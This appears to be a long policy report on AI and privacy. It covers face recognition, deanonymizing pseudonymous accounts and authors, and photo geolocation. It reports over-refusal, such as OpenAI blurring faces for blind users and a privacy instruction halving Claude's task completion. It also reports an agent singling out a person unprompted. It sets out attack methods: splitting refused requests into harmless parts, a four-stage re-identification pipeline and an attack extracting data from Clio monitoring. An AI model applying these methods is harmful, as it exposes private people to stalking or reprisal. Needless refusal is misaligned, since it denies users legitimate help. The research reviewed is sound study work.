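Software first detects the faces in a picture without identifying anyone. It then turns a face into a template, a list of numbers representing it, and compares it with templates from other pictures. Each comparison produces a score from 0 to 1, and the software reports a match if the score passes a threshold, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its face service. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that both faces belong to the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more correct ones.

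How much a match reveals depends mainly on what the software compares the face with. A banking app may compare a new customer's selfie with their passport photo, and Anthropic's identity checks work similarly. The customer has already given a name and supplied both pictures, so the bank learns only whether they are who they claim to be.

An album search compares a face with others that the user has labelled. Google Photos groups similar faces, and the user can attach names and relationships to the groups. Gemini then uses those labels to answer questions about the album, according to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*. It can find the user's sister in ten years of holiday pictures, but it has no label for the stranger behind her. Even an album raises some privacy problems, because Google may guess the ages and locations of the people who appear most often, and they may not know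 about it.

A web search compares the face with pictures of anyone, so the user doesn't need to know who the person is. PimEyes, a face-search site, presents itself as a way for people to monitor their own presence online, but its critics call it a tool for stalkers. In a report by Michigan Public (2023), the journalist Kashmir Hill imagined bumping into someone on a train who then takes your photo, finds out who you are and calls you out by name.

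Searching a bigger collection also produces more false matches. Suppose the faces of two different people pass the threshold once in a million comparisons (an invented rate). If someone searches an album of 2,000 labelled faces for a person who isn't in it, they will get a false match about once in 500 searches. Clearview AI, which sells face search to police and other government bodies, claims to have more than 70 billion images (Antipov, 2026, *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал*). At the same error rate, one search of that collection would produce about 70,000 false matches. A real service would set a much higher threshold and show only the closest results, but some of those would still be lookalikes. Some of the results Michigan Public got from PimEyes showed people who had nothing to do with the search.

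A general-purpose model may recognise some faces without such a collection, because it has learned from pictures with captions. It does this best for people who have many pictures online. To name most private people, an assistant would need a face-search tool or other clues in the photograph.

### Microsoft's private licensing system

Since 2022, Microsoft has run what amounts to a private licensing system for the face recognition it sells to other businesses. Its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced in June of that year that new customers would have to apply for access. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get their uses approved or lose access.

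Microsoft also withdrew the features that guessed people's emotions, gender and age. It said researchers don't agree on what emotions are, and nobody can reliably infer a feeling from an expression across different regions and uses. It also feared that customers would use the guesses to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. But it kept the features for controlled uses that help disabled people, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind users. Microsoft could make this exception without asking anyone to prove they were blind, because it controlled what the app did.

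The present terms cover most of what an export licensing officer would ask.

| Licensing question | Microsoft's rule |
|---|---|
| What can the product do? | Anyone may detect faces, but matching them requires approval |
| Who is the end-user? | Only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team, and no US police departments |
| What is the end-use? | The customer must choose from a list of approved uses |
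| Where will it go? | Officials may use it in criminal cases only where the courts are fair and independent |
| What conditions apply? | The customer must notify people, get their consent and delete their data as the law requires |
| Are there later checks? | Microsoft may ask the customer to verify its information again |

The list of approved uses is fairly specific. A broadcaster may search its video archive for a face, and a public body may try to identify a missing person. Court officials may use the service on an adult suspect who has already been arrested. No police force anywhere may use it to identify passers-by in real time through body-worn cameras. Microsoft requires registration even to recognise celebrities in video.

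Microsoft tells applicants to expect an answer within 5 to 10 business days. That is quick for a licence, but the decision is at Microsoft's sole discretion, whereas an exporter refused by a government can often appeal. The customer rules can also block an approved use. US police departments cannot get approval even to look for a missing child, though a foreign force could in principle, because Microsoft has barred them since June 2020. It has promised to keep the ban until the US has strong regulation grounded in human rights.

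There is some evidence that Microsoft enforces these limits. It turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn cameras and dashcams, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. But this is a single case, and Microsoft reported it. Figures on how many applications it has approved and refused, and how many customers it has cut off for misuse, would be much better evidence.

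The system depends on two conditions that an open chat lacks. First, Microsoft has few enough customers to give each one an account team, an arrangement that excludes freelance reporters and families searching for a relative. Second, customers supply their own collections of faces, such as a company's staff. An approved customer can therefore identify an employee at the door, but not a stranger walking past the building.

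General-purpose models have made this system harder to maintain. In 2024 Microsoft extended its limits on police face recognition to Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, including some that read images. Image-reading models might do some of what the face service does, so without the new limits, a customer refused the face service could have tried one of them instead. A provider that restricts its face-search tool also has to check whether its ordinary assistant can do the same job.

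### Be My Eyes and GPT-4 with vision

In March 2023 Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, began testing an app with OpenAI. Users photographed whatever was in front of them, and GPT-4 with vision described it. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met or came across on social media. A sighted person gets this information by looking around or into a mirror. One tester wrote about how much it had meant to have relatives described, including some who had died.

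OpenAI was cautious because of privacy, privacy laws and the risk of biased descriptions. During the test, it began to blur faces and turned off descriptions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. Users had already come to rely on those descriptions. Redmond, in an article for the charity Vision Ireland, recalls an "extreme level of upset" and heated arguments in Facebook groups, where some people blamed Be My Eyes.

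On 18 September, Be My Eyes replied with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It accepted that identifying people raised complicated legal issues that would take time to resolve, but said its users were asking for basic descriptions of what people looked like. Without them, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone.

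The dispute is a clear example of over-refusal. OpenAI wanted to prevent identification, but blurring every face also prevented descriptions that wouldn't have identified anyone. People who couldn't see the picture themselves lost the most. Be My Eyes users could still ask a human volunteer for help, but not everyone wants a stranger to look at a picture of them.

Descriptions of faces did return. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* recounts how Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, used Be My Eyes to assess her own appearance. The article is mainly about the psychological effect of models trained on conventional standards of beauty, a real problem but one that has little to do with identification.

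### What the 98% refusal rate measured

OpenAI reported that it could get GPT-4 with vision to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone in a photograph, and that it had reduced the model's accuracy at naming people to 0%. The test pictures included celebrities, members of Congress, and employees standing in for private and semi-private people. In the accuracy tests, the model chose from five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. The 0% score therefore suggests that the model was declining to answer rather than that it was bad at recognising people.

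The 98% measures how often the model followed OpenAI's rule, not whether the rule was good. Refusing to name a senator counted as a success, just like refusing to name an employee. The model was also supposed to refuse to say whether two uploaded pictures showed the same person, so a blind user couldn't supply a picture of a friend and ask whether the friend was in a group photograph.

OpenAI recognised that its rule was broad and asked whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, the British mathematician who died in 1954, and whether blind people should get special consideration. Turing is an easy case because identifying him can't help a stalker and his photograph is already in many history books.

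### Strangers, celebrities and captions

Anthropic adopted a similar rule for Claude. In the standing instructions it published in 2024, the company told Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind", whether or not the person in the picture was famous. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss the person with that name but shouldn't confirm that the face was theirs.

Those documents from 2023 and 2024 don't show how ChatGPT or Claude handles photographs now. Neither do the companies' usage policies or OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec tests, which left out images. Providers could show how their current models behave by publishing separate refusal rates for private people, celebrities and captioned photographs.

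Captions should be the easiest of these cases. If a newspaper photograph has the names of four ministers printed underneath, an assistant that reads them out has not recognised anyone's face. OpenAI's exception for material that users supply also supports reading them out, because the names are already in front of the user. Doing so helps blind users a lot, though it adds almost nothing for sighted users. The assistant should attribute the names to the caption, which may be wrong or list people in a different order from the photograph.

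A name badge on a stranger's jacket is a little different, because reading it aloud tells the user only what is visible in the picture. If the user then asks where that person lives, the assistant can refuse to look for the address even though it has read the badge.

An assistant can also name someone without matching their face. When Meta's AI named the two daughters of the woman singing in her car, it had apparently relied on relatives' posts. A rule that covers only face matching would not have prevented this, so a provider needs to restrict naming private people as well as matching faces.

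### NameTag, the code in Meta's app

On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had put code for a face recognition feature called NameTag into the app that accompanies its smart glasses. The feature was not switched on. People had downloaded the app onto more than 50 million devices, according to *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* (Dellinger, 2026). *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that Meta had added core parts of the feature as early as January.

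The app would have compared faces from the glasses' camera with profiles stored on the phone and told the wearer the name of anyone it matched. The matched person would have received no notice, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026).

Meta removed the code the next day. Its vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, complained that WIRED had waited until its fourth paragraph to mention that the feature wasn't enabled. He told the magazine that Meta had made no final decision about what to do, if anything. Stone had a point, since there is no sign that anyone used NameTag to identify a stranger. But Meta can put the code back in a later update, and Dellinger notes that the company had discussed face recognition for its glasses as far back as 2021 and that the New York Times had reported on an internal memo about plans to add it.

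The risk of such a feature would depend largely on whose profiles were on the phone. If they belonged only to friends who had agreed to it, NameTag would be a wearable version of a labelled photo album, and very useful to a blind person. It would be closer to PimEyes if the phone held the profiles of everyone with a public social media account. Storing the profiles on the phone would help protect them from theft, but it wouldn't protect a bystander whom the wearer wanted to identify.

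Glasses also make it a little easier to ask about a stranger without her noticing. The man on the train only has to look at her, whereas to ask a chatbot he has to raise his phone, take a picture and upload it, and she might see him do it.

### Clearview's tool for building a profile

In September 2026 WIRED reported that Clearview was testing InquiryIQ, a prototype that automatically combines a face match with other facts about the person. According to Antipov, Clearview's login page had sent files containing traces of the tool to visitors' browsers before they signed in. The files included thousands of lines of interface code, but not the part that would show how well the tool works.

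An investigator starts with an ordinary Clearview face search and selects the results that look right. InquiryIQ then searches websites and images by itself and runs face recognition on any new pictures it finds. It builds a "Candidate Graph", a map of possible identities and the connections between them. The resulting profile can include addresses, phone numbers, employers, social media accounts, aliases, arrest records and associates. The investigator can also enter the person's race, sex and age, which, according to the interface, helps the AI make better decisions in later searches.

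Antipov estimates that compiling such a profile by hand could take an analyst days or weeks. InquiryIQ might do it in minutes, which would further erode people's practical obscurity.

The same process can make a mistake worse. If the first match is a lookalike, every later search adds true facts about the wrong person, and the profile looks more convincing as it grows. The interface warns that arrest records, accounts and demographic details may be wrong, and asks the investigator to tick a box confirming that they have checked a result independently before adding it. That rule is sensible, but a busy investigator may tick the box without checking if the profile already looks complete.

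Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview calls InquiryIQ an "analyst assistant" and argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators found their information. That would be an advantage over a detective searching the web manually, provided the system keeps its logs and someone reads them. Clearview hasn't released InquiryIQ, and its chief executive said that no police user had tried it.

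Clearview can also point to cases where face search might do a great deal of good. In October 2026 it announced that an operation on Long Island with the National Child Protection Task Force had located 34 missing children and teenagers (Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026)). This is the company's own account, and measuring how much face recognition contributed would require knowing how many of them the investigators would have found without it. Even if face recognition found all 34, that would be a reason to give the tool to supervised people searching for missing children, not to everyone with a chatbot.

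InquiryIQ appears to run on general-purpose models, so it matters to the companies that provide them. The prototype's interface offered models from xAI and from Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from several companies. Clearview's chief executive said the options let developers compare models, and that the company hadn't decided whether any of them was suitable. But a model that refuses to name a stranger in a chat could still do most of the profiling in a product like this, because Clearview supplies the face match and the model only has to search for information about the person and connect it. A provider would have to prevent that through its contracts with business customers and by monitoring how they use its models.

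### A flat ban or some exceptions

A flat ban on naming anyone from their face is easy to test, and the model doesn't have to decide who counts as famous. It also treats all users alike, so nobody gains by claiming to be a reporter or blind. But it stops the model from naming Turing for a history student or a friend for a blind person at a party, and neither answer would do much harm.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it hoped blind people would someday be able to identify others "just like sighted people do". A sighted passenger on a train recognises friends, colleagues and perhaps the prime minister, but doesn't know who most of the other passengers are. Equal treatment is therefore a strong argument for recognising contacts and well-known people, but not for searching the web for a stranger's face.

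The most useful exception is for the user's contacts, and existing products already come close to it. Seeing AI can recognise people whose faces the user has taught it, according to Tilacum's *What GPT-4o Vision Actually Changed for Blind Users*. An assistant could offer this to everyone, so blind users wouldn't have to prove a disability to use it.

A user can teach the software the face of someone who would object. A man might enter pictures of a former girlfriend and then have the assistant check hundreds of photographs from gyms and bars for her. He already knows her name, but he would learn where she goes. A search of only his own album finds pictures he already has. If the search covers a live camera or pictures from elsewhere, the assistant should require her consent, which she could give, for example, by accepting an invitation on her own phone, and could later withdraw. Asking for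 consent would be a nuisance for a blind user in a large office, and some colleagues would never get round to accepting, but having no recognition at all would be much worse.

Identifying public figures is harder than it seems because an assistant will sometimes mistake strangers for them. Suppose it can recognise 10,000 famous faces and, as before, wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons. It would then match about one in a hundred photographs of strangers to somebody famous. If users uploaded a million such photographs a month, it would misidentify about 10,000. Most of these mistakes would be funny, but being mistaken for a notorious criminal can be dangerous.

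The assistant can reduce this risk by requiring something else in the picture to support the identification, such as a podium with a national seal or a caption naming the event. The picture editor with a photograph of a summit would usually get an answer. Someone who thinks they saw an actor in a clinic's waiting room would not, and shouldn't, because naming the actor would also disclose that the actor was at the clinic. People who work in public without being prominent, such as police officers, don't fit this exception easily.

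The ban should stay for private strangers. Its main drawback is that it denies help to people with a good reason to ask, such as a woman who suspects that a man on a dating site is using someone else's photographs. If the pictures appear elsewhere under a different name, the assistant could tell her so without giving the name. That would warn her to be careful and keep the man in the pictures, who has probably done nothing wrong, from getting an angry message from a stranger.

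The man on the train could use PimEyes instead, but an assistant would save him most of the effort, as with home addresses. It could find her name, employer and street from her photograph in one conversation.

On the severity test, naming a stranger from a photograph can lead to stalking or violence, could affect anyone who goes outdoors, and is hard to undo because people can't change their face. The licensing questions also raise concerns, because in an open chat the user may be anyone with a camera, usually doesn't state a purpose, and can pass the name on or combine it with an address. The provider can't claim it didn't know the danger of face search, since reporters were describing it by 2023. Approval like Microsoft's would suit a few institutions with a defined task, such as a broadcaster searching its archive, but it can't make web-wide face search safe for the public. A general-purpose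 assistant should therefore describe faces, read out visible names, recognise contacts who have agreed to it, and name public figures when the setting supports the match, but it should not name a private stranger from their face.

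## Linking anonymous accounts to real people: the 2026 experiments

Over several years, people who post under a pseudonym may mention their trade, their town, a former employer and a conference they enjoyed. Together, these details can identify someone, much as a birth date, sex and postcode can. In 2026, several research teams measured how well language models identify people by combining such details.

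### The Hacker News test

In February, Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The agent, a model that works through a task in many steps without further instructions, searched the web for each person using a description based on their posts. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost one to four dollars and took minutes. The researchers thought the same work might take a human investigator hours.

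Precision is the share of an identifier's guesses that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of findable people that it correctly identifies, here 226 of 338, or 67%. An identifier that guesses only when its confidence is high usually has higher precision and lower recall.

The researchers needed to know who the users were to score the agent, but they didn't want to unmask anyone who was trying to stay anonymous. So they chose people whose Hacker News profiles linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and had a model delete their names, links, usernames and other direct identifiers. Institutions, interests and even colleagues' names stayed in.

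This probably inflated the agent's success rate. Someone who advertises their LinkedIn page has little reason to be careful about what they reveal, while a nurse who posts about dangerous staffing may leave out her hospital and change a few details. The researchers acknowledge this problem. In their smaller tests, the agent's success also seemed to depend heavily on what people wrote. It named 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, but only 9 of 36 people from a forum about software careers, where many comments were too general to identify anyone.

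### Four stages

To work at a larger scale, Lermen and colleagues divided the task into four stages. In the first, "extract", a model summarizes the details in a person's posts that could help identify them. In "search", software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, which are similar for similar people, and picks the closest candidates from a large pool. In "reason", a stronger model compares the candidates and chooses the most likely one, or none. In "calibrate", a model rates how plausible each match is, and the attacker keeps only those rated above a chosen threshold.

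The researchers then reversed the problem, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each owner's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, an older method adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings had a recall of 0.1%, while the four stages together reached 45.1%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning, since extraction and search alone reached only 4.4%.

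Another test measured almost directly how aggregating harmless facts makes people easier to identify. The researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to match the sets using only the opinions in them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### When most people have no match

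Every LinkedIn profile in the main test had a matching account somewhere in the pool. Outside an experiment, many of the people an attacker looks for won't be in the pool at all, and each of them is another chance to name a stranger. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Here *π* is the share of people who have a match in the pool. Of those people, the attacker matches a share *T* correctly and a share *W* to the wrong person. *F* is the false alarm rate, the share of people without a match for whom the attacker still names someone.

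In a made-up example, *T* is 50%, *W* is 2% and *F* is 1%. If everyone has a match, 10,000 searches produce 5,000 right names and 200 wrong ones, so precision is 96%. If only 100 of the 10,000 people have a match, the attacker names 50 of them correctly and 2 incorrectly, but also gives wrong names to 99 of the other 9,900. The same method's precision is then 33%.

The researchers report that their own method still works when matches are much rarer. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to link the two. They calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision.

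That calculation assumes a false-alarm rate far lower than the experiment could confirm. Among ten million people, 1,000 would have a match and the method would find 90 of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could name only about ten people wrongly, or one in a million, but the researchers had tested just 5,000 people without a match. A result of no false alarms in 5,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate of one in a million, but also with a rate of six in 10,000, which would produce about 6,000 wrong names alongside the 90 right ones. The researchers call their conclusion a conjecture, and an attacker who searches a whole platform may mostly identify the wrong people.

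An attacker with a shortlist has a much easier task. An employer who wants to know which of 100 employees wrote an angry review can assume the author is probably among them. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision was 82% with 100 candidates and 55% with 89,000. The employer is therefore more likely to identify the reviewer than a stranger searching the whole internet is, and also has more power to punish them.

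### The released interviews

The February study also included some people whose anonymity was real. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted by an AI interviewer, about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the interviews of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. As far as they could judge by checking the details themselves, it named nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no name for the other 22.

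A month earlier, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had linked 6 of 24 scientists in the same collection to particular publications, for less than 50 cents per interview. Li also showed that a model that would refuse a request may still help when the request is split into several harmless-looking parts.

Later work supports these results but found much lower rates across the full set of interviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also identified six scientists, though they couldn't tell whether these were Li's six. Two teams then tried to identify all 1,250 interviewees. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found 43 matches that were consistent across repeated runs. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) kept 53 matches, but its count allowed cases where the search had only narrowed the interviewee down to a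 few people, such as co-authors on one paper. These counts are 3% to 4% of the interviews. The rates in the first two studies were about a quarter because the researchers had selected scientists who described their research.

Anthropic didn't publish the interviewees' names, so none of these teams could be certain of its matches. Wen and Li therefore had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. The five best of their 15 model set-ups each identified 47% or 48% of the subjects. These people had sought publicity, so the figure is weak evidence about the average person. When only confident answers are counted, the models identified an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors, perhaps because a professor's publications point to one person while an actor shares each credit with a large cast.

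### Naming an author from one text

These methods rely mainly on what people reveal about themselves, but recent models can also recognise someone's writing style. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described how Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified Piper as the author of an unpublished 125-word passage. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that another journalist, Tom Chivers, got the same result with part of his 2019 book. That is weaker evidence, because the book may have been in the model's training data.

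In December, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) published a much larger test, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models one text at a time, without web search or a list of possible authors, and asked who had written it. The texts included 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of these reviews.

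It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. The rate was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% for people who hadn't posted there at all. The models almost never identified writers whose names they rated as unfamiliar. People who have written little in public are therefore fairly safe from this method at present. But Fable 5.2 recognised nearly twice as many commenters as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

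Subject matter also helps a model identify writers, so changing their punctuation isn't enough to keep them anonymous. When Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a few keywords about a recent paper's topic, it correctly guessed one of the authors for 12% of papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text. Having another model rewrite Reddit comments to disguise their authors was only a partial defence, reducing Opus 5.5's success rate from 17% to 10%.

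When Fable 5.2 rated its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. An employer who acted on such answers would punish the wrong person about one time in eight. That person may also be someone close to the author. When Piper gave Claude writing by friends who publish little, it named other people from the same circle. Lermen and colleagues argue that a careful identifier has no reason to make more wrong guesses about average internet users than about the people in their tests. Piper's few trials suggest a possible reason, that friends write alike and the model picks the friend whose writing it has seen most.

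Many people who ask who wrote something have harmless reasons. An assistant can help a student find the source of a poem, or a historian find out who wrote an unsigned pamphlet in 1790. But if a living person has left their name off a text, naming them is re-identification, and the assistant should decline. This will disappoint a woman whom an anonymous account has abused for months. The assistant can still help her organize the messages for the platform or the police, who may be able to trace the account from its records instead of guessing from its writing style.

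A reporter who suspects that a minister secretly runs an account to attack critics has a stronger claim to the assistant's help. The assistant can confirm that the suspect holds public office, and the use of that office is a public matter. It could reasonably test the reporter's evidence, such as by checking whether the dates fit, but it shouldn't name a suspect based on writing style alone.

Models rarely decline such requests at the moment. When Desai and colleagues used Fable 5.2 through the API, which developers use to build it into their own software, it gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments. When they used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it gave no answer for 323. Since the same model behaved so differently in the two products, the provider could presumably make it refuse more often in both.

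### What a single message leaves out

A rule that judges each message separately can catch a request to identify who wrote a pasted text, because the whole request is in one message. The rule fails when someone gathers and combines details about a person over several messages because, as Lermen and colleagues point out, each stage of their method resembles work that people request for ordinary reasons.

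An assistant may identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables of invented records, one of them anonymous, that had one person in common. They asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 singled out the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to 7% and zero, while the share of tasks completed fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

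The same instruction lowered task completion more when the user named someone and asked the model to find that person's anonymous record, for example to check whether a customer was posting fake reviews. With the instruction, Claude 4.5 completed 45% of these tasks instead of 99%, which Ko and colleagues call over-refusal. GPT-5 still completed 82%, so a drop that large isn't inevitable. Both models are now old, but a provider could repeat the comparison on its current model before adding such an instruction.

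A provider should also check what an agent has collected, not only what it tells the user. Wen and Li told 12 model set-ups not to identify anyone in 143 of their artificial interviews, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%. But of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it in 37%, and its answer still described the person in 58%, sometimes in enough detail for the user to finish the search. Checking what was collected is feasible when one agent does the whole job, because the provider's own records then contain every step.

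### Monitoring, volume limits and data releases

Monitoring an account over time provides some of the context that a single message lacks. But according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a defence that pools requests from unrelated people can make innocent requests look like parts of an attack.

To pool requests correctly across several accounts, a provider would have to work out which accounts belong to the same person, which is itself a kind of re-identification. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested how well this works on two collections of real conversations. At a setting that accepted 10% of false matches, the method linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of users in a set of programming sessions, but for only about 10% in a set of general chats. That is far too unreliable a basis for closing someone's account.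 If providers got better at it, they would be re-identifying their own users, a practice they forbid those users to carry out on others.

Monitoring can also leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack on Clio, a system that summarises how people use an assistant so that staff needn't read individual chats. The attack extracted a disease from 163 groups of summarised chats, and a model meant to check the summaries for privacy problems flagged almost none. Providers should keep such monitoring narrow, for instance by looking for attempts to unmask the same private person repeatedly or to unmask people in bulk.

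Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly outsiders can collect users' posts, and restrict bulk downloads. These measures make it harder to search for thousands of people at once, though they also hamper researchers who study online abuse. They do little to stop a man who wants to unmask one former girlfriend and is willing to spend four dollars. The measures also come too late to stop existing models from recognizing writers by style, because the models in Desai and colleagues' test worked from memory. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what those models have already learned from them.

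Taking care before releasing data protects people more reliably than acting afterward, and a mistake can expose them many years later. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without their names. Two decades later, Ko and colleagues selected 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an AI agent identified ten of the people behind them.

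Removing names does little to prevent this. After Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in their 143 interviews, at least one model still identified the subject in 85% of them. They had chosen only interviews whose subject at least one model could identify before masking, so the figure measures the effect of masking rather than the share of people who can be identified. Removing the most revealing passages worked better, but those may be the passages researchers most want to read.

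Participants also need to know the risk before they agree. Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its AI interviewer had assured people in the largest group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them, which they could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity.

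An assistant can help people avoid being identified through their writing. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that estimates how identifiable a text is and recommends changes. A whistleblower could use such advice on a draft complaint. The assistant can point out details that might identify the writer without saying who they point to, which also limits the harm if the user has pasted in someone else's complaint.

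Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic that providers can detect and block this kind of misuse. They are probably right about determined attackers, such as intelligence services, who don't need a provider's permission. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the privacy instructions in the later experiments prevented many identifications, and someone acting out of curiosity or anger will probably start by asking an assistant, so refusals can stop many of those people.

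Unmasking an account links a name to everything its owner ever posted there, which can cause grave harm that nobody can undo. A dissident may go to prison, an abuse survivor may have to move again, and a wrong match can bring the same harm to someone who wrote none of the posts. Almost anyone who has posted a lot is at risk. On the licensing questions, the end-user may be an employer, a government or a former partner, and the end-use may be invisible if the user splits up the request. Once the provider has given out a name, it can't usefully restrict how the name is used. It also can't claim ignorance, since the experiments are public and Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing them. A general-purpose assistant should therefore refuse to name the private person behind an anonymous account or an unsigned text, and should consider the whole conversation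 and everything its searches have gathered when deciding. Researchers who need to test whether a data set is safe to release could apply for wider access.

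## Photographs in the news: locating a scene and unmasking an officer

Anonymous accounts often include photographs, which can reveal where the owner was even if the text never mentions a place. Geolocation means working out where someone took a picture. Reporters use it to check whether a video of an air strike comes from the town in the caption, and a stalker can use it to find a woman from a picture of her on her balcony. People also try to identify who is in news pictures. In January 2026, users of Grok asked it to show the face behind an immigration officer's mask.

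### Clues in a picture

Georgia Tech, an American university, describes how one of its planning students located a photograph of a country road. A house with white walls and a red, hip-shaped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the location to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia. Each clue was weak by itself, but each new one ruled out most of the places that remained.

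Signs can help even if they don't name a place. According to a training article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, a "no bikes" sign probably comes from a country like the Netherlands or Denmark, because only a place full of bicycles needs one. Shadows help too. At midday they point north in places north of the tropics and south in places south of the tropics. The length of a shadow shows how high the sun stood, which rules out most of the globe if the investigator also knows the date and time.

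Reverse image search, an older method used by tools such as Google Lens, reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint of its colours, shapes and textures and looks for matches online, without reasoning about what the picture shows. It works very well on published photographs but often fails on one that a witness posted ten minutes ago. Most chatbots instead seem to describe the picture in words, search for those words and refine the search, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), a report on tests by Columbia University's Tow Center. Given a press photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity picked out a Spanish-style number plate, southern European stonework and muddy brown water, and correctly identified the city, date and photographer.

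Grok identified many of the same details but placed the flood in Venice because of the words "Venice Beach" on someone's T-shirt. When a chatbot got the place wrong, it usually got the date and photographer wrong too.

### From holiday snaps to "superhuman"

Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars and abuses using public sources, began testing the newer chatbots in June 2025. It asked 20 models to locate 25 travel photographs taken by its staff, and compared their answers with those from Google Lens. A few ChatGPT models, led by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

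Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models, in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. It dropped five pictures that it had since published and scored each answer from 0 for no attempt to 10 for the right neighbourhood, trail or landmark. Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to recognise the Dutch seaside town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel. Several older models had named another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, and the new GPT-5 named France. GPT-5 did clearly worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had meanwhile withdrawn. The test used only 20 pictures, so small differences between models mean little, but most of the 24 confidently gave a wrong location at least once.

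The models have improved much since then. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* reported how well models could locate 6,000 photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr without search tools or access to the location data. Anthropic compared the results with published ones from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View scenes.

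| Model or player | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | No figure |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | No figure |

Anthropic concluded that the best models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" with outdoor photographs. The comparison with human players is loose, because the players saw different pictures and could turn around and move within the scene. Anthropic had also removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The column on the right matters more for privacy, because a guess within a kilometre is close enough to be useful to someone looking for a person. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have nearly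 the same median error, but Kimi placed far more pictures within that distance.

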